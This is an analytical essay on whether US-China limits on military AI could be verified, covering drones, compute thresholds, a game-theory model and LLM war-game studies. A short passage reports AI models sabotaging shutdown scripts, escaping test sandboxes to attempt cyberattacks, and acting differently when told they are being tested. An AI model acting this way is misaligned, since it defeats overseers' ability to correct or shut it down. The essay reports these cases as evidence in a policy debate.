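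The INF negotiators also made checking easier by including missiles with conventional warheads in the ban, so inspectors never had to prove that a particular medium-range missile was nuclear. But both countries also had to give up conventional missiles that they might have wanted. The ban on all small armed drones that Lamberth and Scharre suggest follows the same logic.

### Autonomous weapons

Software on a small attack drone can find a vehicle, classify it as a tank and follow it. In one configuration, the drone sends the picture to an operator by radio and attacks only if the operator approves. In another, it attacks as soon as the software's confidence score is high enough. Both configurations use the same airframe, camera and explosive, and may differ in only a single setting. Armies also have a legitimate reason to want both, because an enemy who jams the radio link can prevent the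 operator from approving an attack.

A rival watching the drone in action might not be able to tell which configuration it was using. The rival could detect the drone's radio traffic, but if the messages are encrypted, an approval may look the same as a routine position report. An absence of traffic would prove little either, since the operator may have approved the target before launch.

Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as approval. American and Chinese experts have discussed AI and national security since 2019 in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. They found they needed parallel glossaries to understand each other's terms, according to Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Fujimoto and Benz cite a recommendation by the neuroscientist Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues that governments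 agree on levels of autonomy. Without a shared scale, the two sides could disagree about whether a violation had occurred even if they had the same evidence, though a scale would not make violations easier to detect.

A government could get round the problem by keeping hard-to-falsify records of its weapons' attacks. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed such a scheme in 2013. In a simple version, the control station stores a record of every attack, including what the camera showed, what the software recommended, who approved the attack and when. It then calculates a short code, called a hash, from that record and the previous record's hash. If anyone later changes or deletes a record, the hashes no longer match. The government sends the hashes to an international body straight away but keeps the records secret unless somebody alleges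 a violation.

This eases Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because the hashes reveal very little about tactics or sensors. But a matching hash shows only that nobody has altered the record since it was hashed, not that the army recorded every attack or that the information was true to begin with. Investigators would need independent evidence of an attack, such as wreckage or a video, and could then ask the government to produce the corresponding record or explain why it can't.

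Records could also make a vague rule about human control more specific. If one operator approved 200 targets in an hour, each would get an average of 18 seconds, and an agreement could set a longer minimum. Investigators still could not tell whether the operator had spent the time thinking. A country at war would be reluctant to show its enemy how it chooses targets, so any check would probably have to wait until the fighting ended. There is no public record of rival armed forces testing such a scheme together.

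Lamberth and Scharre consider two other ways to stop a government from changing a weapon's software after an inspection. Engineers could put the approved code into read-only memory or build it into a specialised chip, so changing the code would mean replacing a part. Or inspectors could fit each weapon with a device that alerts them to any change to its software. Lamberth and Scharre warn that these alerts could be dangerous. If a navy installed an ordinary software update on the eve of a conflict, its rival might assume the navy had abandoned the agreement.

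Both methods would also have to work on an enormous scale. SALT I covered about 4,000 launchers across both sides, whereas Ukraine alone built more than a million drones in 2024. No one will inspect the chips in a million cheap drones, most of which will be destroyed within weeks. The methods are more plausible for large, expensive autonomous weapons, such as uncrewed warships.

### Software that advises commanders

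Software that recommends targets or courses of action is even harder to inspect, because there is no weapon to examine. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the Centre for European Policy, cites preliminary evidence that large language models have made overconfident targeting recommendations in live operations, and calls for commitments that other countries can verify.

The first difficulty is that software can be copied. A government that blew up a missile silo had one fewer, but an inspector who sees an army delete a program from one computer can't tell whether copies exist elsewhere. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the *Foreign Affairs* essay, notes that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models, whereas inspectors can track and account for the material in a bomb. Meta tried to restrict access to its language model LLaMA, but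 in 2023 somebody posted it on the internet forum 4chan.

Software updates are just as serious a problem. An inspector could compute a hash of a targeting program to confirm that it was the version both sides had approved. But Lamberth and Scharre observe that a government could install another version after the inspector left, far more quickly than it could build another missile. To prevent this, inspectors would have to stay or leave monitoring equipment behind. Few generals would let a rival connect a device to a military headquarters' network, whatever its purpose.

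A general-purpose model may summarise intelligence reports or rank targets without any change to the software, depending on what its users ask. Armed forces can also adapt a finished model to a new task with a little extra training. An inspector could therefore know exactly which model an army had without knowing what the army used it for.

Cryptography may eventually help with part of this. A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a government could in principle prove that its software had passed an agreed test while keeping the software secret. Lamberth and Scharre regard such verification as a future possibility. The proof would cover only the software that the government chose to submit, and would not establish which program its officers would use in a war.

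Nuclear command and control has these problems too, and it is also extremely secret. In an interview in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, the political scientist Sheena Greitens asked how much a promise to keep humans in nuclear decisions means when "it's really hard to verify any use of AI in nuclear command and control". The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

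A government would benefit from installing a firebreak even if its rival did not, because no leader wants a software fault to start a nuclear war. The two sides could therefore discuss how to design firebreaks without inspecting each other's systems. But if a government already planned to install one, its promise to do so would have little depth, because it would give up nothing.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

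Governments have a better chance of monitoring the largest models, at least during training. Training one requires thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, along with the electricity and cooling to support them. Using a trained model takes much less computing power for each task, and copies can spread. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that training is the best stage to control a model through its compute.

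A monitor could begin by counting chips. A small number of companies make the most advanced ones, so governments could record them as they leave the factory. The monitor would then look for data centres, which are large buildings with conspicuous power supplies, and compare the number of chips found there with the number sold. This is fairly similar to counting missile silos. Establishing what the chips are doing is harder, because the same building may be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or analyse intelligence.

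Daley describes how two governments might check compliance with a limit on military AI. Laboratories and data centres would have to keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint secretariat would receive selected records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. For example, if a site had 10,000 chips but its records covered the use of only 6,000, the secretariat would ask how the other 4,000 had been used. If it did not believe the answer, it could request a controlled visit.

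The speed of detection also matters. If the secretariat discovers a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the other side can no longer respond in time. Daley therefore wants chips to report during training, and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

Most of this is still only a proposal, though governments already have experience restricting chip sales. Daley cites recent work in which researchers measured and reduced how much information leaked in six limited verification tasks. This is evidence that monitors can get their answer while learning less about other things. But nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could do this against a government determined to cheat or spy.

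A limit on training would also miss much of military AI. An army could keep using every model that existed when the agreement took effect. The software that guides a small drone needs so little compute that a ceiling on the largest training runs would not affect it. The limit would apply to future general-purpose models, including civilian ones. A government might fear those models most, but limiting them would not limit autonomous weapons.

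### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Suppose two governments agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The number is meant to stand for a certain level of capability, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If training efficiency doubles every year, then after three years a developer could reach the level that worried the negotiators with an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the limit.

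Measured rates have been faster. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed had halved roughly every eight months since 2012.

| Time for the required compute to halve | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Share of the original after three years |
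|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (assumed) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 1/8 |
| 9 months (image recognition) | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/16 |
| 8 months (language models) | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | About 1/23 |

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed halves every 5 to 14 months or so. Over three years, it would fall to about a sixth of the original amount at the slowest rate and to less than a hundredth at the fastest. Both studies cover the years before 2024, and progress since then may well have been faster, as AI companies now use AI to improve their own methods.

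Falling compute requirements also make violations harder to find. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A developer would need about 32,000 of them to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the required compute halved every nine months, about 2,000 would be enough three years later. Many more organisations have 2,000 chips, and a site of that size is easier to overlook.

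MIRVs undermined SALT's limit on launchers in much the same way, but negotiators on AI know about the problem in advance. They could write automatic reductions in the threshold into the agreement, but they would have to guess the rate. If the threshold fell too slowly, it would miss dangerous models, and if it fell too quickly, it would cover ordinary companies and give their governments a reason to leave.

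Lowering the threshold would not help with models that become more capable after training. Daley points out that reasoning models, which do more computing before they answer, can gain new abilities without another training run. Daley therefore treats training compute as a useful warning sign for the near future, and expects that monitors will have to change what they measure.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

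Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. The argument concerns an agreement less demanding than SALT, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let the secretariat monitor them, but would not limit their size. Each side would get a warning of what the other was building.

The chip-use reports that reveal an undeclared run might also, over time, let an analyst work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its equipment is and how quickly the country could turn its computers to military work. Combining the reports with satellite images and hiring records would reveal more. A government also has to consider what a rival with better AI might extract from the stored data in ten years.

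Suppose access for monitoring is measured on a scale from 0 to 10. The United States needs at least 5 before it will trust Chinese declarations, and China will tolerate up to 6, so any level from 5 to 6 would satisfy both. Then analytical software improves, and the United States can learn as much from access of 4 as it once did from 5. China realises that the same software can find more of its secrets in whatever it hands over, so it lowers its maximum to 3. Monitoring has improved, but no level of access is now acceptable to both governments.

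Domestic politics can widen the gap. If China provides less information, American opponents of the agreement can point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more intrusive checks. Those demands make China more afraid of spying, so it provides even less information.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows that politicians decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. In the test-ban talks of 1963, for example, neither side had calculated scientifically how many inspections it needed. Opponents of a full test ban also argued that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The effect was real, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it.

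Negotiators would have similar arguments about AI. They would have to decide what size of undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Some technical objections would identify real defects, and others would be pretexts from people who opposed any agreement.

Daley's argument is convincing as a warning, but it does not apply to every improvement in monitoring. The effect of better monitoring depends on whether it increases the inspected government's fears faster than it reduces the other side's need for access. The neutron detector improved verification without increasing the risk of spying much, because inspectors could use it to answer only a narrow question. They could use general-purpose analytical software to answer thousands of questions, including many that nobody has thought of yet. An AI agreement would therefore need instruments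 more like the neutron detector.

This is close to Daley's recommendation of "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected government should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Daley also suggests that a panel trusted by both sides test proposed ways of cheating and publish how likely they are to succeed, without explaining how to carry them out. This would make it harder to reject an agreement because of a purely hypothetical trick, though it would not end the political argument.

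### The more hopeful proposals

Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification, one of the works in Hatz's review, was more optimistic. Baker argued that, with enough preparation, checking AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips could be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. This would include developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing private information. In 2025 Baker and several colleagues described six largely independent approaches to verification, using features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once, but the researchers acknowledged that much of the technology did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested.

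The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers believe that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The ban is strict, since outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twenty times the upper threshold.

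Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a secret run large enough to be banned would be very slow. But they would take only about 18 days to reach 10²², so the rule would be much less effective at stopping unapproved runs of medium size.

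Better training methods could also defeat the rule. If efficiency continued to double every nine months, after five years a developer could use about 10²² operations to match a model that takes 10²⁴ today, and a training run that small would need no approval. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. This is far more intrusive than anything in SALT, which did not restrict research into better missiles.

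The draft does not avoid Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Scher and colleagues hope that chips will eventually have tamper-resistant monitoring built in, but until then inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. If armed forces refused to admit inspectors to their own data centres, the ban would have a large gap. Admitting them would show rivals where some of the forces' most important computers were and how they were used. Scher and colleagues believe that the scheme would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but that further advances in AI would weaken it. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

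In September 2026, an American expert, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and a Chinese expert, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, made much more modest proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants the United States and China to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang wants to ban AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy.

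These rules are clearer than a general promise of human control, but a victim would have trouble telling whether an attacker had broken them. Sisson notes that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country it attacked might not know whether a person had ordered the attack. The evidence would be inside the attacker's systems, as with a drone. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The official channel for AI incidents they announced later that month has no verification mechanism either, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

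Governments can start testing ways to check a limit before they agree on one. The Group of Scientific Experts, which included scientists from rival countries, spent two decades from the 1970s developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiators used its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, but its network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Daley thinks AI researchers, chip makers and government agencies could begin similar trials through parallel national exercises or unofficial contacts, though they would have to work much faster than the Group did.

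## Would the United States and China gain from a mutual limit?

Better verification would help only if both governments preferred keeping the limit to breaking it. A simple game theory model shows when they would, and which beliefs on either side would make an agreement collapse.

### When restraint pays

Suppose the two governments agree to forgo some military use of AI, and each decides every three months whether to keep to the deal. Each time, a government receives a payoff of R if both comply, P if both race openly, and T if it cheats while the other complies. T is larger than R because cheating is tempting, and R is larger than P because a race leaves both worse off.

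As in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, each government discounts the future. It multiplies the next period's payoff by δ, a number below 1, and a payoff two periods away by δ². If one side cheats, the other finds out after k periods, and both race openly from then on.

An honest government receives R in every period, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A cheat receives T for k periods and P from then on, which adds up to [T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well if

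δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, restraint holds if the other side discovers cheating within six periods, or 18 months, and fails if discovery takes seven. An honest government's payoffs total 30, while a cheating government's total 28.7 if discovery takes six periods and 30.9 if it takes seven.

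If officials come to believe that a secret breakthrough would give them a decisive military lead, T rises, so the other side has to discover cheating sooner.

| T | (T − R)/(T − P) | Longest delay in discovery at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 7 | 0.67 | 3 periods |
| 9 | 0.75 | 2 periods |
| 25 | 0.92 | None |

With T at 25, the agreement fails even if the other side discovers the cheating after one period. Whether AI can bring a decisive advantage therefore matters as much as how well anyone can verify a limit.

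A government that expects to win an open race also has a higher P, and if P exceeds R it has no reason to sign. Donald Trump came close to this view in September 2026, when he played down calls to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). Both governments can expect to win even though they can't both be right. Expecting the race to end soon weakens an agreement nearly as much, because later periods then count for little. If δ is 0.7, restraint holds only if discovery takes a single period.

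These payoffs are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. The model also leaves out the harm an honest government suffers before it discovers the cheating, which might deter it from signing. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, reaches a similar condition without algebra. Wagman, who once chaired Israel's authority against money laundering, argues that the two countries can do without trust or perfect verification as long as cheating is detectable enough, and harmful enough to the cheater, that keeping the agreement is the better strategy.

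### A leader and a follower

The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in 1972, but the United States leads China in AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects the main estimates of the gap. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. IFP, an American think tank, calculated that the difference in compute should produce an American lead of about 13 months. It estimated that Chinese developers make up half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

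It is hard to write a limit that both sides would accept when they start from unequal positions, for example if the leader has 16 units of compute and the follower has 1.

| Limit | Leader may have | Follower may have | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 16 | 1 | The follower, which stays behind |
| Both cut by half | 8 | 0.5 | The follower, for the same reason |
| Equal ceiling of 16 | 16 | 16 | The leader, which must wait while the follower catches up |
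| Equal ceiling of 4 | 4 | 4 | The leader, which must also make deep cuts |

American critics of limits tend to imagine an equal ceiling, while Chinese critics tend to imagine a freeze. Both groups can be right that the limit they imagine would favour the other country.

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Chinese laboratories benefit from following closely behind, since they can copy proven American methods and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. Compute also has diminishing returns. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. By this rough estimate, American laboratories could give up half their compute and lose about three months of their lead. This might reassure Washington, but Beijing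 would see it as proof that a slowdown is meant to keep China in second place.

A lead in commercial models isn't necessarily a military lead. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* puts the United States ahead in capital and compute, but China ahead in open-source models, power generation and the use of AI in government and industry. The two countries could in principle trade concessions across these areas, much as SALT I let extra Soviet launchers offset American bombers and warheads. But there is no obvious way to weigh data centres against drone factories.

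### Positions in Beijing and Washington

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development. He wrote that a slowdown would require China's cooperation, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China to preserve the American lead. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the essay a Cold War playbook full of provisions to contain China.

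Chinese officials object to the terms proposed for limits on military AI, not to discussing such limits. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and Xi Jinping wants a global framework for governing AI. In a position paper on military AI submitted to the UN in December 2021, China urged countries, especially major ones, not to seek absolute military advantage, but it did not name a limit it would accept on its own forces.

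*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, has a chapter on security governance in "emerging fields". The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, notes that the chapter covers AI, cyberspace, outer space and technology controls, whereas the first such white paper, in 1995, covered only traditional arms control. By including technology controls, Beijing signals that it sees access to foreign technology as part of the same negotiation, while Washington has treated its chip restrictions as a matter for the United States alone.

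American policy has mostly aimed to win. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes its stated aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A government that means this literally cannot accept an equal limit. It could still accept a narrow rule, such as human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed in November 2024.

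### What the armed forces are building

On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to help adopt autonomous and robotic systems faster. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, preparations will begin with Project Agincourt, which brings military operators together with entrepreneurs to develop prototypes. A second effort, Project Meridian, will study future warfare and report by 28 January 2027. Its leaders are Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril.

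The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* gives a target date of 1 October 2027 and reports that Congress still has to approve it. A four-star officer would lead it, with some of the powers over people, money and purchasing that normally belong to a military service. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will set up its own component of the command.

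The weapons are further along than the organisation. The US Air Force and Navy are developing semi-autonomous aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters, and the Navy is working to field the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker. The military already uses uncrewed boats for surveillance in the Middle East.

China publishes less about its programmes than the United States does, but they cover many of the same areas. Its 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2024 it reorganised its armed forces to create separate branches for cyberspace and for information networks. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025 it displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots, though the parade didn't show how many of these systems work or how much they can do without an operator. Its navy has also built an amphibious assault ship, the *Sichuan*,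 with a catapult that analysts expect to launch drones.

Neither government seems to be holding back in anticipation of a deal. The American command could make a later limit harder to accept, because it would have a budget to defend and officers whose careers depended on autonomous weapons. Hegseth wants this permanence and argues that "lasting change must be anchored in military command structures".

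Nobody knows how useful AI weapons will be in a major war, whereas by 1972 both superpowers understood missile silos well. This uncertainty gives generals a reason to avoid commitments. Private companies also build the most capable models, so a government would have to regulate its own industry to keep to an agreement. That difference from 1972 is shrinking as governments start to license models, which puts them in a better position to enforce limits. MacCarthy describes how the United States now uses export controls to decide who may use the most powerful American models, and how China is moving towards a similar system.

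How much other countries matter depends on what the limit covers. Russia, Ukraine, Turkey, Israel and Iran all make military drones, so a US-Chinese limit on drones would leave out many producers. Few countries could train a leading general-purpose model, so for some years a limit on the largest training runs might need only the United States and China to sign. But such a limit would be less effective if companies published their models for anyone to download, as Chinese developers have typically done.

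### The case against signing

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg oppose limits altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China would cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. They also argue that China is behind, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down.

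They add that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can write a legal brief or help with a phishing campaign. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the chips, manufacturing tools and expertise it needs, rather than negotiate.

Their historical evidence does not support so broad a conclusion. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but the victors had imposed those limits on a defeated country. Dodge and Hochberg also acknowledge that other governments knew of the violations and lacked the will to respond, so better detection would not have helped. They cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 initiative, as a warning that shared nuclear technology can end up in weapons programmes. But the initiative was meant to spread the technology under supervision, not to cap it.

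Their description of Soviet compliance as extremely poor is incomplete. Moscow broke the ABM Treaty with its radar near Krasnoyarsk, but it mostly kept to SALT's numerical limits and destroyed the missiles covered by the INF Treaty. Its largest deception was the secret expansion of its germ weapons programme, under a treaty with no inspections. This record is a reason to distrust promises about targeting software, which nobody can yet check, but it is a weaker objection to limits on large data centres.

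China would also need time to erase an American lead by cheating. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead when both sides pause, China secretly continues, and the United States needs two months to return to full speed after finding out. If it finds out after four months, China has gained at most six months and is still slightly behind. If it finds out after a year, the lead is gone. So Dodge and Hochberg's fear is reasonable for a limit that takes a year to check, but exaggerated for one that takes weeks.

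Some of Dodge and Hochberg's evidence counts against their policy. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking such chips through cloud services. Export controls that are this easy to evade will not reliably deny China the technology either. They reply that stricter enforcement could preserve the American advantage for closer to ten years than five, but they do not explain what would protect the United States after that. According to a closing note, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article containing the material on chips and Atoms for Peace.

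*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is more favorable to diplomacy. It recommends talking to China about AI but signing nothing. It approves of crisis channels such as the Cold War hotline but warns that talks can drift into binding limits. Its first example is the Washington Naval Treaty. R Street argues that when Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, the other navies had spent years planning around limits that Japan no longer accepted.

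The treaty was less one-sided than that account suggests. It held Japan to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to either the United States or Britain, which was a large part of why Japan left. The limits also stayed in force for two years after Japan gave notice, so its rivals had time to prepare. For much of the treaty's life, Congress paid for fewer ships than the limits allowed, and it did not authorise the navy to build up to them until March 1934.

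R Street's other example, the Biological Weapons Convention, is better evidence because the Soviet violations were secret. R Street argues that AI would be similar because it has no equivalent of naval tonnage and an honest research programme looks the same as a dishonest one. R Street is right about software, but inspectors can count chips and data centres.

Talks can favour one side even if they produce no agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who values dialogue because Washington can learn from it where Chinese AI is going. Chu also mentioned learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese negotiators who read that would have good reason to share less.

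### Dangers that both sides share

Wagman suggests starting with outcomes neither government wants, such as losing control of an AI system that can copy itself or evade oversight. The two sides would agree in advance on warning signs, including a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or growing attempts by models to manipulate their tests. If those signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, both sides would slow or stop specified kinds of development.

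This danger has already appeared in tests. Dodge and Hochberg describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. In 2026, several unreleased models broke out of the restricted environments where companies were testing them and attempted cyberattacks. Dodge and Hochberg oppose treaties but consider it extremely important to control the spread of such systems.

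If officials took these risks seriously, both T and P would fall, because a secret programme could go wrong as easily as an open race. With T at 4 and P at 0 in the earlier example, restraint would survive a 13-period delay in discovery instead of a six-period one. A change in how officials see the danger could therefore help an agreement as much as a large improvement in monitoring.

The United States and China do not always need a mutual limit to address a shared danger. Each government has its own reasons to stop its models from escaping, and it can improve its security without the other's agreement. A mutual limit becomes useful when safety measures slow development, because a government that pauses alone may fall behind.

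The risk of accidental escalation is a clearer reason for agreement. If American and Chinese autonomous ships met near Taiwan, each might react to the other within seconds, before any officer understood what was happening. Neither navy can remove that risk by changing only its own software. Both could adopt a rule to keep a safe distance, like the one the American and Soviet navies adopted in 1972, while giving up very little.

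The two countries' interests in cyberspace are more mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. MacCarthy writes that American officials fear Chinese use of such models against US infrastructure, while Chinese leaders fear the reverse. Both countries are vulnerable to such attacks but also want the ability to carry them out. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. About four of the attacks succeeded. A government with such a tool is unlikely to give it up, though it might promise not to use it against a rival's nuclear command systems.

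### Language models in simulated crises

Several recent studies test whether language models would make a crisis more dangerous. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

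The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of random accidents that Payne had built into the simulation. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game but won 75 per cent of the games with a time limit, in which it escalated much further.

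The rules explain some of this aggression. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. One of the two fictional leaders also had a written profile describing a high tolerance for risk. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and no humans played for comparison.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of simpler questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied details such as the country the model was advising. They put each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. A model's five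 answers to the same question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time.

The benchmark also included questions about whether a country should cooperate with an arms control agreement. GLM and Gemini advised against cooperating about 70 per cent of the time, while ERNIE and GPT favoured it slightly more often than not. These answers partly reflect the yes-or-no format. When the researchers added "none of the above" in a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing cooperation on certain conditions. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results cannot show whether the models are more warlike than officials.

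Small changes in wording can also alter the results. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with a sentence saying the model was being tested for alignment with human values. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same fictional crisis in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, it found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

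None of these experiments tested a system that an armed force uses, with that force's data and instructions, and with officers who can ignore the advice. They are better evidence of the models' inconsistency than of how a real crisis would unfold. That inconsistency is still a problem for negotiators. A government could not reassure its rival by publishing a test in which its model behaved cautiously, because the rival would want to know what the model recommended when the prompt did not mention a test.

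### Trade restrictions as leverage

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", or restrictions that would hold China back, to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

In the model above, such a threat lowers China's payoff from an open race. If the restrictions lower that payoff by 2 in every period, P falls from 1 to −1, and restraint holds with a delay in discovery of ten periods instead of six. But a threat encourages a deal only if China can avoid the penalty by agreeing. In the Los Angeles Times report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to advanced computing anyway.

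China can also retaliate. Trump backed down in 2025 after effective Chinese retaliation in the trade war, according to GZERO Media. That summer, the researcher Sam Winter-Levy said that American officials were hesitating to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, partly because they feared China would restrict exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products need (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). If Beijing expects Washington to back down again, it has little reason to make concessions.

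Observers disagree about how much China needs American chips. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that Beijing did not want the chips on offer. GZERO Media regards continued smuggling as evidence that China still depends on American chips, but notes that China is investing heavily in its own industry. Both can be true, since Chinese companies may want the best chips now while their government wants to stop needing them. In that case, the threat to withhold chips would weaken every year.

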